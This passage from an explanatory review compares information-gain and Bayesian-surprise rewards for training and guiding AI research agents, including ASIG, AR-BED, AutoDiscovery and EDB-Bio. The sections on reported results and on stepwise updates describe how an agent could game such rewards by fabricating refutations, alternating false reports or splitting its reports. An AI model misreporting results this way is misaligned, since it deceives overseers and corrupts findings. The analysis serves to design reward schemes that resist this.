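ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but helped the larger one only slightly. It was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. The BED-LLM figures come from a reimplementation and are much lower than those of Choudhury and colleagues, who reached 63% on animals with an 8-billion-parameter model. The two teams also counted success differently. Choudhury and colleagues extracted the system's best guess after each turn without counting it as a question, whereas Hartmann and colleagues required the player to use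 a question to name the target.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from EIG. After training, the smaller model guessed specific targets much earlier than before, which the reward for success directly encourages. In one game where the target was a fir, the trained model established that the plant was an evergreen conifer and then tried pine, cedar, spruce and fir. The untrained model asked whether the plant was a conifer, was evergreen and had cones, then used its last question to ask whether it was a maple. Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of the two rewards.

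They also tested the trained models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. These differences could easily be chance, because each figure would have a standard error of about 1.3 points even if the test used all 1,412 MediQ cases.

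### Scoring with a separate model

Kriz and colleagues keep the scoring separate from the model they train, Gemma-4-E4B. They use AR-BED, the method mentioned earlier, which has a fixed list of targets and a larger model to judge the answers. The targets are 200 animals with equal starting probabilities, and the judge is GPT-5, which is much larger than Gemma-4-E4B.

GPT-5 first plays 250 games with 100 of the animals as targets, and the researchers take 1,200 positions from these games. At each position, Gemma makes eight attempts, each time writing some reasoning and then one question. The reward is the question's EIG over the animals still in play, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the possible answers, and GRPO reinforces both the reasoning and the question. There is no reward for success. After training, Gemma plays without the list and without GPT-5 as a scorer.

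A fixed scorer gives the same question in the same position the same reward throughout training. In ASIG, the model that supplies the beliefs changes during training, so the reward can change too. Training could therefore raise the score by altering the beliefs instead of improving the questions.

AR-BED identified 43.3% of animals that had not been training targets. It also beat the untrained model on plants, celebrities and countries, none of which appeared in training. Reasoning alone does not explain these gains, because letting the untrained model reason before each question lowered its success rate in all four categories. Training Gemma to ask questions without reasoning helped on animals, but results in the other categories were inconsistent, and on plants it did worse than the untrained model.

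Kriz and colleagues also ran BED-LLM and ASIG for comparison. AR-BED did better than both in most categories, although ASIG matched it on celebrities when allowed to reason. A game took 38.9 seconds with AR-BED and 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM, about 61 times as long. AR-BED's training steps were 2.9 times faster than ASIG's.

The comparison favours AR-BED in two ways. Its reward draws on GPT-5's knowledge of animals, while the other two methods had to rely on a small model's. The researchers also ran ASIG without its reward for success, to compare the information rewards alone. The results therefore support using a good external scorer when one exists, but they do not show how AR-BED would compare with the full version of ASIG.

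The list also affects what the model learns. Increasing it from 100 to 200 animals raised the success rate on animals only slightly, from 41.3% to 43.3%, but raised the rate on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%. A list of only mammals produced a model that did much worse on other animals.

To test the approach in medicine, Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on Twenty Questions games about diseases, with 50 diseases from each of three specialties. They then let it ask five questions per case in MediQ. GPT-5 played the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the answers, so only the questions differed between the trained and untrained models.

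| MediQ cases | Untrained | AR-BED |
|---|---|---|
| 95 in dermatology, with diagnoses not used in training | 90.5% ± 3.0 | 94.7% ± 2.3 |
| 92 in specialties not used in training | 84.8% ± 3.8 | 90.2% ± 3.1 |

The figures after ± are standard errors across cases. They do not cover differences between training runs, and there was only one trained model. The number of correct diagnoses rose from 86 to 90 in dermatology and from 78 to 83 in the other specialties. This is weak evidence, although the probability that GPT-5 assigned to the correct answer also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% in dermatology and from 72.8% to 78.1% in the other specialties. This model had practised on diseases, whereas ASIG went straight from games about everyday things to MediQ, so this model's larger gains do not show that the skill transfers better.

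### Why averaging over outcomes helps training

AR-BED could have rewarded each question based on the answer it actually received. This realised reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer changes the probability of the true target. The reward is 1 bit if that probability doubles and −1 bit if it halves. Its average over targets and answers drawn from the scorer's own model equals the EIG.

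A single realised reward can be far from this average. With a prior of 0.5, the 0.9/0.1 test from the previous section has an EIG of 0.531 bits. Nine times out of ten, the result is correct and raises the probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.9, for a reward of 0.85 bits. One time in ten, the result is misleading and lowers that probability to 0.1, for a reward of −2.32 bits. The reward for an unrelated coin toss is always 0. If a GRPO group includes one attempt with the test and another with the coin toss, the coin toss will get the higher realised reward one time in ten, even though the test always has the higher EIG.

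Noise in the realised reward would slow learning, but with enough attempts the misleading results would average out and the model would still learn to prefer the test. This reward also requires someone to know the true target, which is easy in a game and usually impossible in research.

Kriz and colleagues trained one model with each reward from the same positions. On animals, the model trained with expected reward had a success rate of 43.3%, compared with 34.0% for realised reward, and gained 0.48 bits of information per question rather than 0.42. Identifying one animal among 200 takes 7.6 bits, or about 18 questions at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. Expected reward also did better on plants and countries, but on celebrities realised reward had the higher success rate, 23.3% compared with 17.3%.

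Each success rate comes from 150 games. If the games are independent, the standard error is about 5.6 points for the 9.3-point difference on animals and about 4.6 points for the 6-point difference on celebrities. Neither result is conclusive by itself, and repeating the games with the same two models would not show how a second round of training would turn out.

The rewards also differed in their averages, not only in noise. The training targets came from 100 animals, while the scorer spread its probabilities over 200. Kriz and colleagues show that in this situation the average realised reward is the EIG for the actual targets plus a bonus, absent from the expected reward, for questions whose answers the scorer predicts badly. If mammals were more common among the 100 targets than on the full list, for example, "Is it a mammal?" would earn extra realised reward because the scorer's probability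 of a yes would be too low.

### Rewarding a step for what it makes possible

So far, each question has earned only its own EIG. A multi-step reward adds the EIG of the questions that follow:

R = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the EIG of the current question, r₂ is that of the next, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later information less weight. During training, the model continues the game for a few turns, and the first question's reward is the whole sum.

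A reward that looks more than one step ahead matters when a useful first step reveals nothing about the answer by itself. Kriz and colleagues adapted a test case with 32 possible diseases and 24 tests for them, in three blocks of eight. Only one block works for any given patient, and which one is independent of the disease. A 25th test reveals which block works. Its EIG about the disease is exactly zero, so a one-step reward doesn't train a model to choose it. Under a two-step reward, it receives γ times the EIG of the next test, which the model can now pick from the right block.

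The researchers trained a very small model with each reward. The one trained on two steps learned to start with the 25th test almost every time. The table shows how often a correct Bayesian calculation could name the disease from the tests that each model chose:

| Tests run | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

These figures come from one training run per reward, but the evaluation covered all 96 of the environment's combinations of disease and working block.

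In Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped much less. Over the next three questions, a model trained with a two-step reward gained 0.0116 nats more per question than one trained with a one-step reward, a small difference given that a typical question yields about 0.33 nats. A simulation with GPT-5 also suggests a modest benefit. Choosing the first question for its expected effect over two questions left about 26 possible animals after both, compared with 28 when choosing it for its immediate EIG. At most points in the game, some question divides the remaining animals fairly well, so asking a less informative question now to set up a better one later seldom helps much.

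Laboratory work includes other steps like the 25th test. Calibrating an instrument provides no information about whether a compound slows bacteria, but the next measurement may be uninformative without it. A one-step reward for information about the compound would give no credit for the calibration.

### How far Twenty Questions is from research

A player of Twenty Questions is given a lot of information that a researcher has to work for. The player knows that there is a target and what category it belongs to, and the answerer confirms a correct guess. In AR-BED's training, the scorer also has a complete list of the possible targets. A scientist asking why a bacterium has stopped responding to a compound has to think of the possible explanations first, and the true one may not be among them.

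Each answer also arrives within seconds and uses up one question, whatever the question is. Real experiments can take an afternoon or a year, and an agent trained on EIG alone would choose the year-long one for a slightly higher score. Gandhi and colleagues list among BoxingGym's shortcomings that it has no resource limits and that the agent only adjusts the settings of an experiment somebody else designed.

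The outcome model is probably the hardest part to replace. GPT-5 can supply the probability that a horse is a mammal because people have long known the answer and written it down. For a new experiment, the scorer needs the probability of each result under each explanation, and scientists often run the experiment because they disagree about those probabilities. MediQ is the closest either training method has come to this situation, but its patient records already contain the answers, and the correct diagnosis is one of four options.

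## Paying for expected learning or for surprise

A scorer can compute EIG before an experiment runs. Alternatively, it can wait for the result and reward the agent for how far the result moves its beliefs. The usual measure of that movement is Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi applied to human attention in 2005:

surprise(x, y) = Σ_h p(h | x, y) · log₂ [ p(h | x, y) / p(h) ]

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior. It is zero if the result leaves every probability unchanged, and it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

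### The same reward on average

If the scorer gives a hypothesis a 5% chance, a positive result on the 0.9/0.1 test raises that belief to 0.321, a surprise of 0.533 bits. A negative result lowers it to 0.006, a surprise of 0.047 bits. The scorer expects a positive result 14% of the time, so the average surprise is 0.14 × 0.533 + 0.86 × 0.047, or 0.115 bits, which is also the test's EIG. The average surprise always equals the EIG, because averaging the surprise over the outcomes gives the same average of log-ratios from which both forms of EIG came.

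If the scorer's model is correct and the results are reported honestly, the two rewards favour the same experiments. Surprise is noisier, which slows learning, as in AR-BED's comparison of expected and realised reward.

Surprise is much easier to compute in practice than EIG. Computing EIG requires the probability of every outcome under every hypothesis, while computing surprise requires only the scorer's beliefs before and after it sees the result. In open-ended research, where nobody can list the possible outcomes, surprise may be the only one of the two rewards that a developer can compute.

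### When the reported result can be wrong

If the agent reports the result itself, it can increase a reward for surprise by always reporting a positive. It then receives 0.533 bits per test, instead of the 0.115 it would average by reporting honestly. A reward equal to the expected information gain is 0.115 bits whatever the agent reports.

The gap is widest on settled questions. Suppose the scorer is 99% sure that a known antibiotic slows a bacterium, and the agent proposes a decisive test. The EIG is only 0.081 bits because there is almost nothing left to learn. But if the agent reports that the antibiotic does nothing, the surprise is log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits, about 82 times as much. Because the surprise of a single result can far exceed the initial uncertainty, an agent rewarded for surprise gains most by inventing refutations of well-established facts.

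Bugs have the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose one such antibiotic in a hundred really fails, and the analysis code reverses the answer in one run out of a hundred without the scorer knowing. Half of the apparent refutations then come from bugs. The average surprise rises from 0.081 to 0.146 bits while the EIG stays at 0.081, so training on surprise would reinforce whatever habits made the code unreliable.

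An agent can also exploit a result-blind reward over a sequence of experiments, because the scorer carries its beliefs forward. Starting from a prior of 0.5, an agent that alternates between reporting positive and negative results can move the scorer's belief back and forth between 0.5 and 0.9 forever. Each pair of tests earns the agent 0.742 bits of EIG, even though the question contains only 1 bit in total. With a reward for surprise, each pair earns 1.268 bits. To prevent this, developers have to take the results from the instrument or the code instead of the agent's report.

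Bayesian surprise resists ordinary noise, unlike the improbability of what the agent observes, a reward that people also call surprise. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) compare rewards that encourage an agent to explore a simulated environment. Some of these are based on errors in predicting what happens next. In a noisy environment, they can keep rewarding the agent for visiting places it already understands, because random events there remain hard to predict. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards based on information gain fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about how the environment works.

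That protects against the unrelated coin toss, which changes no belief about the antibiotic, but not against a bug, which changes the belief because it looks like evidence. The distinction matters less in a simulated environment, where the simulator supplies the observations and the agent cannot make them up.

### AutoDiscovery

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that uses Bayesian surprise as its reward. The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Language-model agents then propose an analysis, state a hypothesis about what it will show, write and run the code, and review the result. All the experiments are analyses of existing data. The reward directs the search for hypotheses and does not train the model.

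The system measures belief by asking a language model whether the hypothesis is true or false, n times before the analysis and another n times after showing it the results. With GPT-4o, n was 30.

The system turns the answers into a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α / (α + β), and the distribution becomes narrower as α and β grow. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value as equally likely, the system adds the number of "true" answers to α and the number of "false" answers to β. If a is the number of "true" answers before the results and b is the number after them, then:

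prior = Beta(1 + a, 1 + n − a)

posterior = Beta(1 + a + b, 1 + (n − a) + (n − b))

Suppose the model answers ten times before the results and ten times after, with 8 "true" answers in the first set and 1 in the second. The prior is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The posterior is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The mean has crossed 0.5, so the reward for the hypothesis is 1. If the mean had stayed above 0.5, the reward would have been 0.

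The KL divergence in this example is about 3.5 bits, but its size doesn't affect the reward. A fall from six "true" answers to four earns the full reward because it brings the mean to exactly 0.5, which counts as a crossing. A fall from ten to one earns nothing because the mean only drops from 0.92 to 0.55. The rule therefore favours hypotheses whose mean starts near 0.5, and it can give no reward when a firm belief is overturned.

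The two sets of answers are combined by formula because the model's answers after seeing the results may not reflect its earlier belief. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan, for which its initial mean belief was 0.96. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Its new answers alone put the belief at 0.51, as if it had held no earlier opinion, while the formula gave 0.74.

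The formula keeps some of the prior, but how much it keeps is a convention. It gives the answers after the results the same weight as the answers before them, however strong the evidence is. In a February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues made this weight adjustable. If the later answers counted half as much, the mean in the worked case would fall only to 0.56, and there would be no crossing. A true Bayesian update would take the weight from the outcome model, which this system lacks. As a result, the average surprise need not equal the EIG even when every result is reported honestly.

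The same revision replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean. It also gave the model five possible answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only "true" and "false" available, a model that assigns a claim a 75% probability may answer "true" nearly every time, so its answers overstate its confidence.

The rewards guide a tree search. Each node in the tree is a hypothesis that the system has tested, and the language model proposes new ones after reading the chain of experiments that led to that node. To choose where to extend the tree, the original system scores each branch as follows:

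score = (surprises in the branch / visits to the branch) + C · √(2 · log(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. The constant C sets the balance between them.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the search with data on hurricanes. One hypothesis is that damage rises with wind speed, which would be unsurprising. Another is that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts how much damage the hurricane does. A language model is likely to give this a probability below 0.5 at first, so a significant result can raise the probability above 0.5.

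A significant result may also be a fluke. The system tests 500 hypotheses on each dataset, and if all of them were false, about 25 would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The reward would then be highest for the flukes that seemed least plausible beforehand.

### What the tests of AutoDiscovery measured

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science. They compared its tree search with four simpler searches that used the same reward and budget of 500 hypotheses. One proposed every hypothesis independently, one followed a single chain, one always extended the best-scoring branch, and one kept the eight best candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more hypotheses that were surprising than the others did, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

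When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery only tied with the search that always extends the best branch. They suggest that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so a cleverer search helps less. In both comparisons, they measured success by the reward itself, so the results show that the tree search is good at surprising a language model, but not whether its findings were true.

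The researchers tested whether the hypotheses also surprised people. Three participants rated each hypothesis, and all participants had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tree search with three other rewards, based on asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
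|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The last two columns are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in a model's belief predicts human surprise much better than the model's answer when asked for its opinion. But the participants did not find the surprising hypotheses any more interesting or useful than the others.

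Agarwal and colleagues call the participants domain experts, but they recruited them online, and many had little familiarity with the dataset they judged. Familiarity seems to have made little difference, since the rate was between 62% and 66% at every level.

A more serious limitation is that the survey asked people whether they believed each hypothesis, not whether the analysis was correct. A false finding could contradict their beliefs as easily as a true one, so we can't use the 67% figure to distinguish discoveries from bugs.

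In a separate check of the analyses, two annotators from the research team examined 175 experiments from one dataset, on body weight. They judged that 98.6% of the experiments could test the hypothesis and that 98.0% of the implementations followed the plan. These figures suggest that the typical experiment is sound, but errors could be more common among surprising results. If one in five sound experiments counted as surprising and every faulty one did, an overall error rate of 2% would become 9% among the surprising results. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the language model occasionally uses variables that are not in the dataset, which may produce spurious findings without human oversight.

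### Beliefs left stale during a search

AutoDiscovery compared every result with the language model's prior from before the search began. Suppose the search finds that wealthier people in a survey save more, and then tests the same relationship among men only. The second result would follow almost directly from the first, but the prior would not take the first into account. The system could therefore reward the agent more than once for essentially the same fact, which is why it is a mistake to use the original prior for every run.

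*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, before asking for its prior. A result counted as surprising if it moved the mean belief by at least 0.3. Across five datasets, a search of 200 hypotheses originally produced 85.1 surprises on average. With updated priors, it produced 31.8 fewer, a drop of about 37%.

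This is a net figure. The earlier results eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises, but they also misled the model about other hypotheses, creating new surprises equal to 16% of the original number. Showing the model the whole search history removed fewer surprises than showing it the 25 most similar results, and used far more computation.

Human experts found a somewhat smaller problem. The researchers showed hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, each with the five most similar earlier results, to specialists in neuroscience and social science. The specialists judged the earlier results informative about 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that had surprised the system, and about 8 of the 32 in social science. These samples are small, but they confirm that some of the surprises were not new.

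The obvious remedy is to compute the reward from the updated beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues tried this, but the search found almost exactly as many surprises as before, measured against the updated beliefs. This is probably because the reward only influences which branch the search extends. The system then picks at random from the hypotheses the model has already proposed for that branch, including any that earlier results have made predictable.

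What helped was changing this choice. The new version makes three changes before it runs an experiment:

- It compares the model's belief with and without the earlier results. If the two differ by more than 0.2, it discards the hypothesis, on the grounds that the earlier results have already gone a long way towards answering it.
- Among the hypotheses that remain, it chooses the one least similar to those already tested.
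- It removes duplicates during the search instead of only at the end.

With all three changes and a budget of 500 hypotheses, searches found 30.62% more surprises by the updated measure, or about 41 more per search. Roughly half of this gain came from removing duplicates. Compared with an original search that also removed duplicates, the gain was 13.37%, or about 21 surprises.

The first change makes the system partly result-blind, because it rejects experiments based on beliefs held before the result. It is still a poor substitute for EIG. Suppose earlier results lower the model's belief in a hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.5. The uncertainty has risen from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so the hypothesis is more worth testing, but the filter would discard it because the belief has moved by 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look after conflicting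 evidence.

### Learning three bits instead of four

There are many ways to measure a change in belief, and they can favour different experiments. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare four of them. If q is the probability of a hypothesis before an observation and p is its probability afterwards, the measures are:

- information gain, Σ p · log₂(p / q), which is Bayesian surprise
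- Brier gain, Σ (p − q)²
- Hellinger movement, Σ (√p − √q)²
- absolute movement, Σ |p − q|

The last two come from work on knowledge-seeking agents, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter studied in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013). Such an agent's only task is to learn which of many possible environments it is in. It starts with a probability for each environment, updates these by Bayes' rule after every observation, and earns its reward from the updates.

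Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which makes 16 possibilities. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two options. One reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals the first three, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. An agent that wants to learn should clearly choose the first option.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
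|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Information gain and Brier gain lead to the right choice, but the two measures of movement lead to the wrong one. Under the absolute measure, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it learns separately. Half of the remaining possibilities drop to zero probability, losing 0.5 in total, and the probabilities of the others double, gaining 0.5. But a single update can't earn more than 2, however many bits the agent learns from it, because probabilities that add up to 1 can lose at most 1 and gain at most 1 in total. The agent can therefore get more reward by learning the same bits in stages.

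Information gain and Brier gain do not have this problem. The expected total of either reward depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs, so it stays the same however the agent divides the learning into steps. With the other two measures, the expected total also depends on the beliefs in between.

This difference matters for AutoDiscovery because Agarwal and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the absolute change in mean belief in their February 2026 revision. Suppose an agent runs the 0.9/0.1 test twice, starting from a prior of 0.5. If it reports both results together, the scorer's probability moves by 0.400 on average. If it reports them separately and the scorer updates after each, the two movements add up to 0.544 on average, because the second result sometimes cancels the first. The agent would therefore earn 36% more by reporting the results separately. The KL divergence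 averages 0.742 bits in total either way.

AutoDiscovery was safe from this exploit as long as it never updated its priors during a search. A system that updates its beliefs and also rewards the change in the mean would be vulnerable to it.

### An alarm that may never ring

Information gain can also fail to separate a good choice from a bad one. Viteri and colleagues show this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display. Play keeps the display on, showing partly random digits and colours, but does not reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

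The agent learns nothing from the display, because it already knows the rule that produces the output. But a reward for improbable observations always leads the agent to choose play, since the random display remains hard to predict. Viteri and colleagues prove that a reward favouring rarely seen observations has the same effect if the agent has at least 64 steps. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had already noticed that some rewards of this kind attract agents to noise.

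For information gain, the result depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately, and listening for the alarm provides the rest over time. If the agent has a fixed deadline, or if later rewards count for less, inspection earns more and the agent chooses it.

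If the agent has unlimited time and later rewards count in full, it earns 2 bits in either mode. In play mode, the agent hears the alarm if it rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the surer the agent becomes that it never will. After five silent opportunities, the probability that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 33. Over time, the agent's expected uncertainty approaches zero, so the total information gain is the same as with inspection, and the agent gets no extra reward for inspecting.

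At any given time, however, the agent that inspected knows the answer, while the other has heard nothing, which is also what it would have heard if the alarm were due to ring later. Viteri and colleagues measure this difference by the worst case over all possible delays. Without inspection, no method of guessing from the record can guarantee an error below 1/2, however long the agent has waited. Information gain does not show this difference because it averages over the prior, which gives very late alarms almost no weight.

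The failure requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the list of possible environments is finite and each has a positive prior probability, total information gain always rewards a strict improvement in what the agent can learn, even without a deadline. Real research projects also have deadlines, so this failure is easier to avoid than the ones caused by bugs or false reports. All of these proofs concern an agent that maximises its reward perfectly, and they do not address whether training would produce one.

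These examples are consistent with the guarantee that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter gave for knowledge-seeking agents, because the choice at the start is permanent. As Viteri and colleagues describe it, an agent that maximises information gain eventually learns to predict what would happen under any course of action still open to it, given certain assumptions about its prior and time horizon. The guarantee does not cover opportunities that the agent has already lost. In the four-bit environment, an agent that chose to learn in stages can predict everything it will ever see, because nothing it can still do would reveal the fourth bit. A laboratory agent would be in the same position if it used up its only sample on the less informative test.

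## How good the agent's prior beliefs are

The calculations so far have taken the scorer's prior as given. A prior can be wrong without anybody meaning to mislead. The scorer may know too little, it may be too sure of what it knows, or, like AutoDiscovery, it may not have taken in earlier results. (An agent may also misstate its beliefs to raise its reward, which is a separate problem.)

### How a wrong prior reorders experiments

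Suppose an agent wants to know how a compound kills bacteria and can run one of two experiments. One tests whether the compound damages the cell wall, and the other tests whether it blocks protein production. Both are as accurate as the earlier 0.9/0.1 test. Two scorers agree on all of this but have different priors:

| | Cell-wall test | Protein test |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A's prior | 0.50 | 0.05 |
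| EIG according to A (bits) | 0.531 | 0.115 |
| Scorer B's prior | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| EIG according to B (bits) | 0.115 | 0.531 |

An agent rewarded by scorer A tests the cell wall, and an agent rewarded by scorer B tests protein production. We can't tell from the calculation which scorer is right.

Suppose the compound actually blocks protein production and leaves the cell wall alone. The agent then starts with the wrong experiment because of scorer A's error. If the cell-wall test comes out negative twice, the EIG of a third run falls to 0.03 bits and the protein test becomes the better choice, so the error delays the agent by two experiments.

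Overconfidence does more harm. If the scorer gives the protein hypothesis a probability of 0.001, the same test has an EIG of 0.0025 bits, and even a test that never errs would have an EIG of only 0.011 bits. If there were only two questions to study, the agent would still eventually test this one. But a real field has hundreds of open questions, and almost all of them would score higher, so the agent never tests the false belief and never corrects it. If the scorer's probability is exactly zero, every test of the hypothesis has an EIG of zero, and no result can raise the probability under Bayes' rule.

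A scorer does less lasting harm by being too unsure than by being too sure. If it gives even odds to something long settled, it will reward a test or two that nobody needed, and the results will then correct its belief.

It takes many results to show whether a scorer's 1% priors are right. A scorer is calibrated if about 1% of the hypotheses it gives a 1% chance turn out to be true, about 30% of those it gives a 30% chance, and so on. If 10% of its 1% hypotheses are true, it will award 0.08 bits for a decisive test of one of them, when the correct reward is 0.47 bits.

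### Testing models on biological hypotheses

EDB-Bio is a benchmark that measures how well language models judge scientific hypotheses from evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, introduced it in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Its 96,000 training hypotheses come from existing data in three fields, with another 2,000 per field for testing:

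- Drug effects: does a certain drug raise (or lower) the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells?
- Gene dependency: does a line of cancer cells need a certain gene in order to grow? The original researchers tested this by knocking the gene out.
- Genetic associations: does a certain genetic variant shift a human trait in a stated direction?

For each hypothesis, the benchmark withholds the measurement that settles it and shows the model up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. For example, one hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the SNU-1 cell line. The evidence includes results from a lung cell line, in which the drug lowered the gene's activity, and a skin cell line, in which the drug raised it by a similar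 amount. The withheld measurement supported the hypothesis.

Igoe and colleagues scored the answers with AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true hypothesis than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The researchers made half the hypotheses true, and a forecaster that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

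GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores of 0.288 and 0.277 were worse than always answering 50% would give. Overall, more of the hypotheses turned out to be true than the models predicted.

The benchmark's design may partly explain this. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, and 9.7% of the pairs of gene and cell line in the dependency data show a dependency. A model that knows how rare such findings are would be right to start with low probabilities, and would then do badly on a test in which half the hypotheses are true. The genetic data, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, fit this explanation. On those data, Opus 5 comfortably beat the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.202. But the explanation is incomplete, because telling the models to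 start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

A simple correction worked better. The researchers used hypotheses whose answers they already knew to fit a curve that converts each model's stated probabilities into more accurate ones. This lowered the Brier scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 to 0.206 and 0.200. The models evidently had useful knowledge but expressed it in poorly calibrated probabilities. The correction requires known answers from the same field, which a new line of research doesn't have.

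### Training on a proper scoring rule

The Brier score can also serve as a training signal. Suppose that a fraction q of some group of hypotheses is true, and the model states a probability p for each of them. Its average penalty is

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

The model controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. If 30% of the hypotheses are true, answering 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 and 0.30 for answering 0. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the real probability gives the best average score.

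Igoe and colleagues used proper scoring rules to train three versions of Ibis0 from an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained two with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − (p − θ)². One of these states its probability immediately, and the other reasons first. They trained the third, a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text, with cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule. The last column of the table gives the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

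| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.066 |

Training fixed the calibration, and reasoning before answering gave no further benefit. Calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated here, but a scorer with those beliefs would rate every hypothesis as equally uncertain.

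Some of Ibis0's advantage comes from familiarity with the data. In genetics, the measurement behind 53% of the test hypotheses had appeared in the training evidence, though removing these hypotheses changed the average scores very little. But before seeing any evidence, the classifier gave the correct answer in genetics an average probability of 73%, and 16 results added only 5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this high starting probability to variants that people tend to inherit together, which carry nearly the same signal. The genetics scores therefore reflect knowledge of the catalogue more than skill in weighing evidence.

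To see how well the classifier works in an unfamiliar field, the researchers trained it on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier score was 0.234 in gene dependency, 0.254 in drug effects and 0.299 in genetics, so in two of the three fields it did no better than giving every hypothesis a 50% probability. The improvement in calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

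### Overreaction to evidence

A scorer also has to revise its beliefs by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues measured this using odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. For each new result, they recorded how far the model's log-odds moved, then used the true answers to work out how far the log-odds should have moved. The slope is the ratio of the justified movement to the actual movement. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means the model overreacts.

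With a slope of 0.5, for example, a model that goes from 50% to 90% should have gone only to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. With a slope of 0.13, which the original Qwen3 had when answering without reasoning, it should have gone only to 57%. At the other end, Ibis0 answering immediately had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. The frontier models fell in between.

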